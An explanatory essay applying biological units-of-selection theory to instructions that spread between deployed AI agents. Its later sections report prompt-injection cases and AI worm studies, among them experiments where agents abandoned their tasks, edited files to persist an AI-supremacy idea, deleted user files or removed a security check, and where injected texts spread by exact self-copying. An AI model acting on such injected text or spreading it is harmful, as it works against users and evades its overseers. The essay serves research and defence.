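# The unit of selection when AI content spreads between deployed systems

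## What can be copied from one deployed AI system to another

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, files and instructions that adapt it to a purpose, such as answering customers or writing code. Nearly all of these parts are text or files, so people and programs can copy them. One company may run the same model in thousands of places at once. A programmer may paste a colleague's instructions into a new project, and one AI system may send another a text that the second acts on.

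Some of what people and programs copy between AI systems affects its own chances of being copied again. Useful instructions are more likely to be copied. A sentence can also lead a system to repeat it in outgoing messages, which makes more copies without anyone's help. Organisms pass on many things together, and biologists ask which of them selection acts on. They call this the problem of the unit of selection. The same question matters in practice for AI systems because a safeguard aimed at the wrong thing may not reduce the spread.

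### The parts of an AI agent

The central part of a deployed AI system is a language model, which computes from all the text so far which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next. What the model learned in training is in its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as numbers that represent the strength of connection between the nodes of a network. Training changes the weights repeatedly, while ordinary use leaves them unchanged. The weights form a large file, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. The developer of an open-weight model publishes that file for download. Other developers keep theirs on their own servers, where customers send text to the model and get text back.

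Most other influences on the model arrive as text. A prompt is the text that a model receives for one conversation or task. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model reads first, usually written by the company or programmer who set up the system. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a documentation page for a program that runs personal agents, describes how the program assembles one for every run. The program writes sections on the available tools, safety, the working folder and the time zone, and adds the contents of several files that the user can edit. One of these files holds operating instructions, another sets the agent's persona and tone, and another holds a profile of the user.

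Instruction files are files that an agent's software loads at the start of each new session. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has one named CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic, the model receives its text as a user message just after the system prompt. OpenClaw puts such text inside the system prompt, but the difference matters little for tracing copies. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes that the model writes to a file for its own later use.

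Tools let the model open and change files, run commands, browse the web or send messages. The model only writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out. OpenClaw's users can keep a file of notes about tools, but editing those notes doesn't add or remove any tools.

The scaffold is the software that assembles the prompt, carries out tool requests, saves notes and calls the model again until the task is finished. A model plus a scaffold makes an agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an AI that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Writers disagree about what counts as part of the scaffold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for the tools and the code that joins them to the model. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) allows it to include extra prompts and memory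 as well. Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, define it as every fixed part of the agent other than the weights, which includes the system prompt. A narrow definition, the software alone, suits the study of copying better, because a sentence can be copied to another system without the scaffold.

Agents also exchange text with other agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated software team that has all of these channels. Its six agents share a list of coding tasks, and each has a system prompt and a memory file. Five of them can also work on a shared set of files, while the sixth can only send messages. Agents use a separate tool to send each other private messages.

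### One harmless note and where it can go

Suppose a charity's staff use an agent to draft letters, and one of them asks it in the chat to end every letter with "With thanks from the river team".

The model itself retains nothing of this. In the usual arrangement, described in Anthropic's programming guide *Using the Messages API*, the software resends the whole conversation with every request. (A feature in testing lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation, but only until five minutes after the last request.) The tenth letter has the sign-off because the scaffold has included the note in the model's input for the tenth time. The scaffold could also leave the note out, or insert an earlier reply that the model never wrote.

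The note drops out of use when the session ends. Each new Claude Code session starts with an empty context window, the text that a model can take in at once. The note may be lost sooner, because the scaffold can replace a long conversation with a summary, a step called compaction. Anthropic warns that instructions which exist only in the conversation may disappear at that point. A copy often survives on disk, since OpenClaw, for example, saves a transcript of each session, but it has no effect unless something loads that transcript into a later session.

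The staff member gets tired of retyping the request and moves it into the instruction file. The scaffold then supplies it at the start of every session, and Claude Code rereads the project's main file from disk after compaction. According to Anthropic's help pages, a change made during a session usually takes effect only in the next one.

Another option is to ask the agent to remember the sign-off. The model then writes it into the memory file, perhaps in different words. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, whichever limit comes first, so a note further down stays on disk but isn't loaded. OpenClaw's daily notes normally aren't loaded either until the model searches for them. Claude Code's memory also stays on one machine, so the note would outlast the session but not spread to other machines.

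It can reach a second system by several routes, of which the instruction file is the simplest. Programmers keep a project's files in version control, which stores every change and passes it to each member of the team, and Anthropic advises teams to put the instruction file there too. Once the charity does so, every colleague's agent starts to thank people on behalf of the river team. The second agent can come from a different maker. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, a shared format for instruction files. Claude Code also reads AGENTS.md by default where a project has no CLAUDE.md.

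An agent can also hand part of its work to a sub-agent, which it starts for one task. OpenClaw gives sub-agents the operating instructions file and the notes on tools, but not the persona file or the user's profile. A sign-off in the operating instructions therefore reaches the sub-agent, but if it is only in the persona file, the first agent has to write it into the task description.

The letters each contain the words "With thanks from the river team" but no instruction to use them. An agent at another charity that reads one may repeat the phrase in its reply, which would mean it has picked up a habit without receiving the note.

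The weights stay the same throughout, so copying them to another computer carries over nothing about the river team. The note could affect a model's weights only if a developer later trained the model on the charity's letters or chats.

### Instructions and data in one stream

So far, the staff have wanted the sign-off. Suppose instead that the request appears in a partner organisation's style guide, and the staff ask their agent only to summarise the guide. The agent summarises it, and from then on ends the charity's letters with the partner's sign-off. This is prompt injection, in which an AI system wrongly treats text in material it reads as an instruction. Nobody in this example meant any harm, though most discussion of prompt injection concerns attackers.

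David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In one example, a candidate hides a line in a CV that instructs a recruiter's scoring system to approve the application. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model follows the hidden line as a command. David C attributes this to how language models work. The scaffold joins the developer's instructions and the outside material into a single text, and the model predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in that process marks any of the text as data that the model must not treat as instructions.

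In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) find the same gap at the model's first step of computation, which turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. A conventional model gives a token the same embedding in an instruction as in a document, so it has to infer the token's role from context. It learns to do this in training and can get it wrong.

Databases once had a similar weakness. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately, so that it is never treated as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix of that kind, because of how current models handle text. Zverev and colleagues propose to change that handling by giving tokens in data a different embedding from tokens in instructions. Developers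 of ordinary models instead put markers around outside material and train the model to give instructions priority over it, which makes mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out.

An instruction, such as one to add a sign-off, takes effect because the model reads it and complies, whether or not the owner wants it. Anthropic describes the contents of CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a hook for anything that must happen every time. A hook is a small program that the scaffold runs regardless of what the model decides. OpenClaw likewise describes the safety text in its system prompt as advisory. Outsiders therefore have many places where they might plant an instruction, and OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) names emails, web pages, tool responses and code repositories.

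### Who or what makes the copy

The sign-off note has moved in three ways. Sometimes a person copies it, for instance by pasting it from the chat into the instruction file. The person can judge the text first, and improve it or decide not to copy it.

Sometimes software copies the note automatically. Version control delivers the instruction file to each colleague, and OpenClaw loads the same file into a sub-agent. These copies are normally exact, and the software makes them regardless of what the text says. They can also include much more than the note. In Claude Code, a fork (a sub-agent that starts from its parent's state) inherits the parent's entire conversation and system prompt.

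Sometimes the model writes the note out again, into a memory file, a task description or a message. What gets copied then depends on both the note's content, which influences whether the model repeats it, and the model, which may shorten the note, reword it or leave it out. Papadopoulos and colleagues make a similar distinction between systems whose shared memory stores incoming text word for word, where "the architecture does the copying", and agents that other agents persuade to pass an idea on. The river team's note contains no request to pass it on. Text is self-propagating if it leads the system reading it to send it to other systems, and researchers have built examples, often called AI worms, to study the danger.

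One transfer may combine these ways of copying. Claude Code has two commands for reusing the instruction files of other makers' agents, and a person starts either one. With one command, the model reads the files, decides which parts are relevant and works them into a new CLAUDE.md, and it may reword the sign-off or drop it. The other command appends a one-time copy of such a file, which keeps the sign-off word for word.

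### Why "what is spreading?" has several answers

Suppose the charity publishes its whole set-up as a template, including the scaffold, the letter-writing tools, a setting that names the model, and the instruction file with the river team's line still in it. If two hundred other organisations download the template, their two hundred agents will begin to sign off for the river team, even though most of those organisations have never heard of it.

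The sentence, the file that contains it and the template that contains the file each have two hundred new copies, so a count cannot show which of them the copying depends on, but comparing cases can. If the charity deletes the line and the downloads continue at the same rate, the line was copied only because it was part of something people wanted for other reasons. If users paste the line into unrelated agents, it has some appeal of its own. Agents may also start to repeat the instruction in their messages, and systems that never had the template may adopt it. The spread then depends on the models that read the text, and a change of model could end it, because one model may follow the instruction where another does not. More than one of these explanations can hold at the same time, and a line may spread for months inside a template before agents begin to pass it on in messages.

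Each account calls for a different remedy. If the line spreads only because it is part of a template that people download, the charity can correct the template and tell those who downloaded it, and a filter on messages between agents would catch almost nothing. If people are copying the line by hand, a remedy has to reach those people or the places where they share instructions. If models are reproducing the line, correcting the template will not change the copies already in circulation, and it makes more sense to check messages between agents or limit what an agent may write into memory and instruction files. If the spread depends on how readily one model complies, its developer can train a more resistant version, although people who have downloaded an open-weight model will still have the old weights on their computers.

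## Replicator, interactor and beneficiary

Biologists have had the same difficulty with genes, organisms and groups. In the 1960s and 1970s, some thought natural selection acts mainly on whole organisms, some thought it acts on single genes, and others argued that it acts on groups. They could agree on every fact about a population and still disagree about the unit of selection, because they used the word "unit" for different things. Biologists and philosophers have since separated these meanings, and the resulting terms can also describe text and software.

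### Lewontin's three conditions

Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. The members of a population differ (variation). Different kinds of members survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). While all three conditions hold, the population will change.

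Lewontin deliberately did not specify a mechanism of inheritance or require competition for scarce resources. Any correlation between parents and offspring is enough, whether genes or culture produce it. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. The conditions also make sense with "population" or "species" in place of "individual", so Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

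One of Lewontin's examples involves no organism. Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of building blocks and an enzyme that copies RNA. The enzyme made many copies, with occasional mistakes. When the mixture included a substance that slows copying, the original RNA doubled in 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant in 2.0. Without that substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended entirely on its surroundings.

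The fact that something could evolve in this way is not evidence that it does. Lewontin noted that biologists at the time had plenty of theory about selection on molecules, populations and species, but almost no direct evidence of it.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith found that Lewontin's 1970 wording needed repair. He imagined a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average even if height has stopped making any difference to the number of offspring. Evolution by natural selection therefore requires offspring to inherit the trait, but not the fitness that went with it. Lewontin's 1980 version has this form.

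Counting offspring can also mislead because it ignores how quickly they are produced. In another of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual produces two offspring by splitting, but type A splits after one day and type B after two. Type A therefore grows by a factor of 2 per day and type B by a factor of √2, or about 1.41. After four days, one A will have become sixteen and one B will have become four. Similarly, if two sentences each reach two new systems, one within a minute and the other within a month, their counts are equal but the first spreads faster.

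### Dawkins's replicator

Lewontin's conditions allow a fairly loose resemblance between parent and offspring. The zoologist Richard Dawkins set a stricter standard in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that organisms and groups don't last long enough to be units of selection, but that genes can last in the form of copies. An animal soon dies, and sexual reproduction breaks up its particular combination of genes.

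Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" so that the argument would cover more than genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes his broad definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and lists three properties he thought mattered. Longevity is how long the replicator lasts as a line of copies. No single molecule needs to last, and a gene loses half its material each time it replicates. Fecundity is how many copies the replicator gives rise to, and fidelity is how closely they resemble it.

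The copying fidelity a replicator needs depends on the strength of selection. George Williams, whose work Dawkins built on, counted hereditary information as a gene only if selection for or against it was at least several times stronger than its own rate of change. A useful variant is lost if copying errors alter it faster than selection can spread it.

The size of a replicator depends on how copying breaks up the material being copied. Matching chromosomes swap pieces when an animal makes eggs or sperm, so a long stretch of DNA is less likely than a short one to stay whole for many generations. Dawkins accepted that if chromosomes never swapped pieces, each whole chromosome would be a replicator, and that the entire genome of an asexual organism is one. Similarly, the sign-off line in the charity's template counts as a separate replicator only if people or agents sometimes copy it without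 the rest of the template.

Dawkins also drew two distinctions among replicators. An active replicator has some influence on its own chances of being copied, while a passive one, such as a stretch of DNA that cells copy but never use, has none. A germ-line replicator can be the ancestor of an unlimited line of copies, unlike a dead-end replicator. The DNA in a chicken's egg is germ-line, while the DNA in its wing is dead-end because wing cells don't produce offspring. Dawkins was most interested in replicators that are both active and germ-line, since he expected adaptations that preserve them to become widespread.

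The sign-off line could fall under any of these headings. It is passive when it sits in a template that people download for other reasons, and active if its wording leads agents to repeat the instruction in their messages. A copy given to a sub-agent is a dead end if the sub-agent finishes its one task without writing the instruction anywhere else.

### Hull's interactor

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould objected that selection can't act directly on single genes. A wolf catches or misses a whole deer, and a gene that makes deer faster is passed on only if the deer that carry it live to breed. Gould was right about deer, but his point doesn't contradict what Dawkins had said about copies. The philosopher David Hull explained in 1980 that this was because people had been using the phrase "unit of selection" for two different roles.

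In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, Godfrey-Smith (2000) gives the definitions Hull settled on in 1988. A replicator "passes on its structure largely intact" through successive replications. An interactor deals with its environment "as a cohesive whole" in a way that causes some replicators to leave more copies than others. In the deer example, the genes are the replicators and each deer is an interactor.

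Dawkins had a similar word, "vehicle", for a body that houses and preserves replicators. Hull's term is more general because an interactor doesn't have to house anything. DNA can itself be an interactor. For example, a transposon is a stretch of DNA that can move or copy itself to other places in the genome, and it acts as an interactor when it multiplies because of its own chemical properties. Hull was also willing to count a bacterium, which divides into two near-copies of itself, as both a replicator and an interactor, whereas Dawkins counted only its genome as the replicator.

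Lloyd (2008) recounts that in 1982 the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed calling the debate about interactors "levels of selection" and keeping "units of selection" for the debate about replicators. Not everyone has adopted these names. Gould and Lloyd (1999), in *Individuality and adaptation across levels of selection*, call interactors "the causal unit of selection", while Dawkins gave that title to replicators. A claim that something is "the unit of selection" is therefore hard to assess until its author says which role they mean.

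### Lloyd's four questions

Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science, found two more questions mixed up in the debate, making four in all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) covers each separately.

In biology, the interactor is the thing whose traits affect how it fares in its environment, and through that how many copies the replicators leave. It may be a gene, a chromosome, an organism or a group, and there may be several interactors at once. People disagree about whether the level of selection is always a matter of fact. Finding an interactor doesn't show that it has any adaptations. According to the encyclopedia entry, assuming otherwise is the most common mistake in reading work on interactors.

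*What is the replicator?* This question is about which things pass on their structure directly, and how large they are. Most biologists in the debate tacitly agreed to call the replicator "the gene", whatever it turned out to be, and then argued about interactors. People who study AI systems can't do the same, because a sentence, a file and a whole template could each be the replicator.

The question "who benefits?" can mean who survives in the long run or who acquires useful traits. Dawkins took it in the first sense and answered that replicators benefit, because only they survive (as copies) and because they start the chain of causes that leads to bodies and behaviour. Godfrey-Smith regards most of this talk as metaphor. Biologists can find out which things survived and multiplied, but he thinks there is no further fact about who "ultimately" benefited.

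*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) covers this disagreement. The philosopher Daniel Dennett considers "who benefits?" central to all evolutionary thinking, and the biologist David Queller finds it useful to think of genes as agents when forming hypotheses. In reply, Godfrey-Smith cites a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Two genes, A and B, each make their carriers produce something that helps their neighbours but lowers their own fitness, and no individual with both genes survives. If carriers of A mix with carriers of B, each kind helps only the other, and both genes spread. Someone looking for a selfish gene that benefits from its own help would wrongly expect the helping to die out.

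*What bears the adaptations?* Lloyd's answer depends on what "adaptation" means. It can mean any trait that results directly from selection at the level in question or, in a stronger sense, a trait that fits its bearer to the environment as good engineering would. The beaks of Darwin's finches are adaptations in the stronger sense, because selection produced new shapes that suited particular foods and were outside the range of beak shapes in the ancestral birds.

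### Four answers for the peppered moth

Peppered moths can be light or dark. When soot blackened the trees in industrial parts of Britain, birds overlooked dark moths more often than light ones, and dark moths became common.

The replicator in this case is the gene variant that makes a moth dark. The interactor is the moth, since a bird eats or misses the whole animal. For Dawkins, the beneficiary is also the gene variant, in the form of its surviving copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on units mentions the species as another possible beneficiary but identifies nobody who defends this option. The moth bears an adaptation in the weaker sense, because selection made its colour common. Nothing here bears one in the stronger sense, because dark moths existed before the soot and selection only increased their share.

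When the air became cleaner, dark moths became rare again. The trees had changed, which made dark moths less likely to survive, and this was enough to reduce the number of copies of the gene. Nobody had altered the gene or interfered with how moths pass it on.

### Whether selection needs replicators

Dawkins and Hull both wrote as if every process of natural selection must involve a replicator. Two philosophers, James Griesemer and Godfrey-Smith, disagree.

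Griesemer replaces copying with reproduction, in which part of the parent's material gointo the offspring, and the offspring then develops until it can reproduce too. A dividing cell does this, but a photocopied page doesn't. Griesemer calls things that multiply this way reproducers, and regards replication as a special form of reproduction that evolved later.

Godfrey-Smith uses retroviruses to object to the requirement that parents and offspring share material. Inside a cell, the RNA of a retrovirus serves as the template for a DNA version, from which the cell makes new RNA. No part of the old RNA molecule ends up in the new one, yet retroviruses evolve. Griesemer has replied that the causal link from parent to offspring matters most. No material passes between computers when they exchange a message, so a strict requirement of shared material would mean that such copying never counts as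 reproduction. Godfrey-Smith's own, broader notion of a reproducer requires only that one can tell which item came from which, so text can qualify.

Godfrey-Smith's case against replicators starts from the point that selection only requires parents and offspring to be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on replication illustrates this with two parents that reproduce asexually, one of size 0.75 that has three offspring and one of size 1 that has four.

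| Pattern of inheritance | Offspring of the parent of size 0.75 | Offspring of the parent of size 1 | Mean size of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak likeness | 0.8, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 | 0.879 |
| Likeness on average only | 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.25, 1.25 | 0.893 |

The mean size of the parents is 0.875. With weak likeness, the two sets of offspring average 0.85 and 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25 and these averages differ by 0.05, so the heritability is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The mean size still rises. In the other pattern, each set of offspring has the same average as its parent, so the heritability is 1, although none of the larger parent's offspring is the same size as the parent. If both parents had left equal numbers of offspring, the mean would have stayed at 0.875 in either pattern, so selection accounts for the whole rise.

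According to the same entry, defenders of replicators answer that when offspring differ from their parents, the differences act like mutations and add variation that selection didn't produce. The change in the population then combines the effects of selection and this added variation, and a description in terms of replicators isolates what selection would do alone. Dennett replies that replicator theorists can accept such populations as marginal cases. He also asks for a mechanism that would make tall parents dependably have tall offspring without an underlying replicator.

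Queller concedes that selection could work without faithful copying, and would call individuals "loose but good-enough replicators". But Queller still finds it useful to reason about genes, because heredity in actual organisms depends on them.

The concession seems right, and it makes fidelity a matter of degree, but low fidelity still limits what selection can achieve. If a difference between two parents shrinks to a fifth of its size with each generation, only a twenty-fifth of it remains after two. Selection can shift the population's average for a while, but it will not easily build one improvement on another.

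### What counts as a copy

Godfrey-Smith defines a copy, or "replicate", by two requirements. It must resemble the original in the relevant respects, and the original must have helped to produce it in a way that accounts for the resemblance. A child's thumb resembles a parent's but isn't a copy of it, since a parent who loses a thumb in an accident will still have children with thumbs. A photocopy meets both requirements, even though the machine does the copying. If two agents running the same model independently write the same sentence, the second requirement isn't met, because neither sentence helped to produce the other.

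Whether a copy resembles its parent in "the relevant respects" depends on the level of description, because no two things are identical when described in enough detail and almost anything resembles its parent when described loosely enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on replication describes this as a general problem in evolutionary theory, and a worse one for culture. Anyone who reports that an item has high fidelity therefore has to say whether the copies match word for word or only in their general meaning.

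A copy may also pass through a different medium on the way. In the exchange with Godfrey-Smith, Dennett imagines a computer that reads the genomes of two people, Herb and Alice, and mixes them as sexual reproduction would. A laboratory then builds the resulting DNA, and a child grows from it. Dennett infers that reproduction is fundamentally the transmission of information. Godfrey-Smith agrees that the child is the offspring of Herb and Alice but rejects the inference, because people can use an information-processing machine for a task that doesn't otherwise involve processing information. On either view, a sentence that someone reads on a screen and types into another file is a copy.

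### Five tests

These debates suggest five questions to ask about anything that spreads between systems.

1. Do copies of the item resemble it, and does the resemblance come from the item?
2. Do later copies inherit its variations?
3. Do those variations affect how often copying happens?
4. What does the copying?
5. What is the interactor?

The first question separates copying from mere recurrence. The second and third are Lewontin's conditions of heritability and differences in fitness, applied to copies. An item that meets the first condition but not the third may become very common without any selection among its versions. The fourth question matters because many things that multiply rely on outside machinery, as the RNA in Spiegelman's mixture relied on the enzyme. Godfrey-Smith calls such things scaffolded reproducers and gives viruses and chromosomes as examples. The fifth question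 comes from Hull.

There is no test for who benefits, because the answer would add nothing to the facts about which items multiplied. There is also no test for adaptations. Good design in a prompt or program is poor evidence of past selection, because a person may have written it to do its job well.

An ordinary computer virus shows how the tests work. It is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs and becomes active when someone runs an infected program.

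Copies of a computer virus resemble the original, usually exactly, because the computer made them from it. Some viruses encrypt themselves differently in each new copy, so two infected files may have little in common on disk. The decrypted code can still be the same, so these copies count as similar only if one compares the code that runs.

Variations are inherited too. If someone changes the message a virus displays, every copy made from the altered version displays the new one. Copying errors are rare, and most that have any effect would break the program, so nearly all useful variation comes from people who edit the code. Selection can still occur because, as Godfrey-Smith notes, the variation doesn't have to be random.

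Some variations affect how often the virus is copied. A version that antivirus software fails to recognise will probably leave more copies than one that it deletes immediately. Others, such as a new spelling in the displayed message, may make no difference.

The infected computer copies the virus by carrying out the virus's instructions, much as a cell's machinery copies a biological virus. People and other software may help, for example when someone sends an infected program to a colleague or a backup service duplicates a whole disk. The backup service would have copied the disk with or without the virus.

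For a computer virus, the interactor is often the whole infected program. Users decide whether to run or share the program, usually without knowing that it contains a virus, and some scanners delete the entire file. Other scanners remove only the viral code and leave the program working. The viral code is the interactor in that case, because it survives or disappears separately from the program.

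## Self-propagating injected text

Self-propagating text is a prompt injection that a system wrongly follows and also passes on to other systems. Ordinary sentences can spread between AI systems this way, but only if the models that read them comply. A computer virus instead spreads as code, which a computer runs the same way every time.

In ordinary prompt injection, the effect ends with the system that reads the text. The partner's style guide worked this way, because it affected only agents that read it. If the charity's agent had copied the instruction into its letters, and other charities' agents had read those letters and copied it into their own, the instruction would have spread without the guide.

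Injected text makes a hop when its host puts it where another system will read it and that system treats it as an instruction. A single hop could still depend entirely on whoever wrote the text, so evidence of self-propagation has to include a second hop, in which a system that received the text from another system passes it on.

The name "AI worm" comes from the computer worm, a program that copies itself across a network. A computer worm usually gets in through a specific software flaw, which programmers can repair. Injected text exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions, which developers can't remove because the model would be useless without it. Models also differ in whether they follow a given text, and the same model may follow it once and ignore it the next time.

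If a host infects each uninfected system it meets with probability p, and meets c such systems while it carries the text, its reproduction number is p × c. When this is above one, the number of new hosts tends to grow with each hop, and when it is below one, the text eventually stops spreading. A host that infects half the uninfected systems it meets has to meet more than two to sustain the spread, while one that infects a twentieth has to meet more than twenty.

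### Two demonstrations from 2024

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, presented Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. They showed in a laboratory that a text could lead a generative AI system to repeat the text in its output and carry out an attacker's task. Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*, lists the tested models as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the open-source LLaVA. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* attributes both worms to systems in which data overlaps with commands.

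Later that year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* examined injections that pass from one language model to another when several agents work together. Papadopoulos and colleagues group both papers with attacks that spread through a shared memory, where the software copies the text. This description only partly fits Morris II, because the model also repeats the text.

### Six agents on one project

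In August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues reported experiments on what they call mind viruses, which are ideas or goals that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. They tested whether agents would spread an idea by persuading each other in ordinary messages. They produced the texts they used with an automated search that generated variants and kept the ones that spread best.

In the team of six coding agents, the researchers put the text into the system prompt of the agent that could only send messages. The other five began with programming tasks, and each agent had 30 turns. Some texts promoted a mostly harmless cause, either whale welfare or AI welfare. Others promoted the supremacy of one country, or of AI over people.

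The researchers judged infection by what each agent had written in its memory file. Before a run ended, the software warned the five agents that their context was about to disappear and gave them one more turn to write down what was important to them. A language model scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning the file clearly advocated the idea, counted as infection. This measure can miss an agent that talks about an idea repeatedly but doesn't record it. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, failed to write about AI welfare in its memory, which the researchers attributed mainly to its limited abilities.

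The idea of whale welfare spread among agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In one run, they wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no way to do so. Agents running Google's Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy. Some abandoned their tasks and altered files so that the idea would outlast the session, and in one of 20 trials an agent ran a network command to promote the idea.

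Much of this spread came directly from the first agent, which could message the whole team throughout the run. When the researchers let it contact only one teammate, so that the rest could only get the idea second-hand, adoption was low, though the idea still spread in some trials. The experiment is good evidence that one persistent agent can persuade its teammates, but it provides little evidence about longer chains.

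### A chain of agents that forget

The second experiment tested those longer chains. Each agent had its own isolated workspace, and agents met only in pairs, with ten turns each to exchange messages. After each meeting, the software wiped the infected agent's context, so the agent could pass the text on at its next meeting only if the text was in its files. The newcomers it met had never been in contact with the first agent.

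A successful text would soon infect too many agents to simulate, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop. With ten meetings, for example, two infected agents would meet five newcomers each. If five of those ten newcomers were infected, each of the five would meet two newcomers at the next hop. The share of newcomers infected at a hop estimates p.

Besides ideologies, the researchers tested texts that asked for one of four actions: writing a cryptocurrency advertisement into a file, marking files in programming projects without telling the user, deleting a user's files, or running an installation script from an unknown source. A newcomer counted as infected if its files contained the content and enough instruction to make it likely to spread the text in its next session. A language model also made this judgement.

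All four action texts spread on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The first agent infected 61% of the newcomers it met. Most later hosts kept the text in their persona file, which the scaffold loads into the system prompt, and these hosts infected 55% of the newcomers they met. At that rate, a host needs to meet about two newcomers for the text to keep spreading.

Some hosts carried a text without following its instructions. This reduced the effect of the installation text, because agents inspected the script before running it.

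The set-up made it easier for text to spread than it might be elsewhere. Most agents had little to do except talk to another agent, and all of them could edit part of their own system prompt. Infected agents with programming tasks often worked on those and never mentioned the text. Newcomers were also more suspicious when the software described the conversation as part of a social network. A short warning in the system prompt stopped the action texts completely.

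### Harmful texts and resistant models

Harmful ideologies generally spread less well than harmless ones. None of the openly harmful ones spread in the chain on Haiku 4.5. A text intended to leak secrets failed on that model too, though it had some success on Gemini 3 Flash. But Haiku 4.5 passed on the text that deleted a user's files. The model seems to have reacted to recognisable harm, so a text's potential for damage only roughly predicts how far it will spread.

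| Model | AI supremacy in the coding team | Action texts in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show that it is risky to call a model immune after testing it on one kind of text. In the coding team, it resisted AI supremacy, as the Claude models did, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful ideas better. But in the chain, it was about as susceptible to the action texts as Haiku 4.5, and the researchers concluded that capability alone predicts resistance poorly.

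With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the chain never started. The first agent removed the text that the researchers had placed in its persona file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its persona file was empty. Both models treated self-copying as a reason to refuse, even when the rest of the text was harmless.

The comparison is somewhat biased because the search had adapted the texts to Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model might resist them only because they were written for different models. That can't fully explain Sonnet 4.6's resistance, since a search directed at Sonnet itself also failed, even with harmless actions. The texts spread well on GPT-5.4 even though they hadn't been adapted to it.

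### Why exact copies kept spreading

Infection rates for the action texts fell slightly at the second hop, where the text often merged with the newcomer's existing persona file, and then stayed roughly level. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the steady rate partly to word-for-word copying, which the texts asked for and agents mostly did, so a newcomer late in the chain read much the same words as one near the beginning. The models and set-up also stayed the same.

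Small losses would add up quickly. Suppose every host meets three newcomers and infects each with probability 0.5. The reproduction number is then 1.5, and one original host leads to an average of about 58 new hosts at the tenth hop (1.5^10). Now suppose that rewording cuts the probability by a tenth at each hop, from 0.5 to 0.45, then to about 0.41, and so on. The reproduction number drops below one at the fifth hop, and the average number of new hosts at the tenth is only about 0.5. In most runs the text would have died out by then.

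Rewording can remove the request to pass the text on, which stops the spread. It can also change the rest of the text while leaving that request intact. Something then continues to spread, but it may no longer be the original idea, as happened with several of the ideologies. Exact copying prevents both problems. The automated search arrived at exact copying by keeping texts that survived more than one hop, and the researchers compare the result to biological viruses and computer worms, which also copy themselves exactly.

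The level rates are somewhat less certain than they look on a graph, because the error bars at each hop take the previous hop's infected agents as given and leave out the chance variation in which agents were infected. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect the true variation at later hops to be larger.

### OpenAI's disclosure

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published a post entitled "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". OpenAI found these injections while working with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), this happened in June, when OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In the experiments the post describes, the attacking model also had the goal of making its target repeat the injection in output that others could read. The finding therefore shows that such injections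 are possible, but not whether they would arise if nobody was looking for them.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, describes examples involving email, files and Slack. The email and file cases used research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5. Besides copying the text, one agent deleted a folder of reports and another removed a security check from a program's build process.

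All of this happened in simulated training and evaluation environments, and OpenAI saw no effects outside them. Cross also points out that each published example ends with one agent copying the injection into its own output. Another agent that read that output might copy the injection too, but the examples don't test this.

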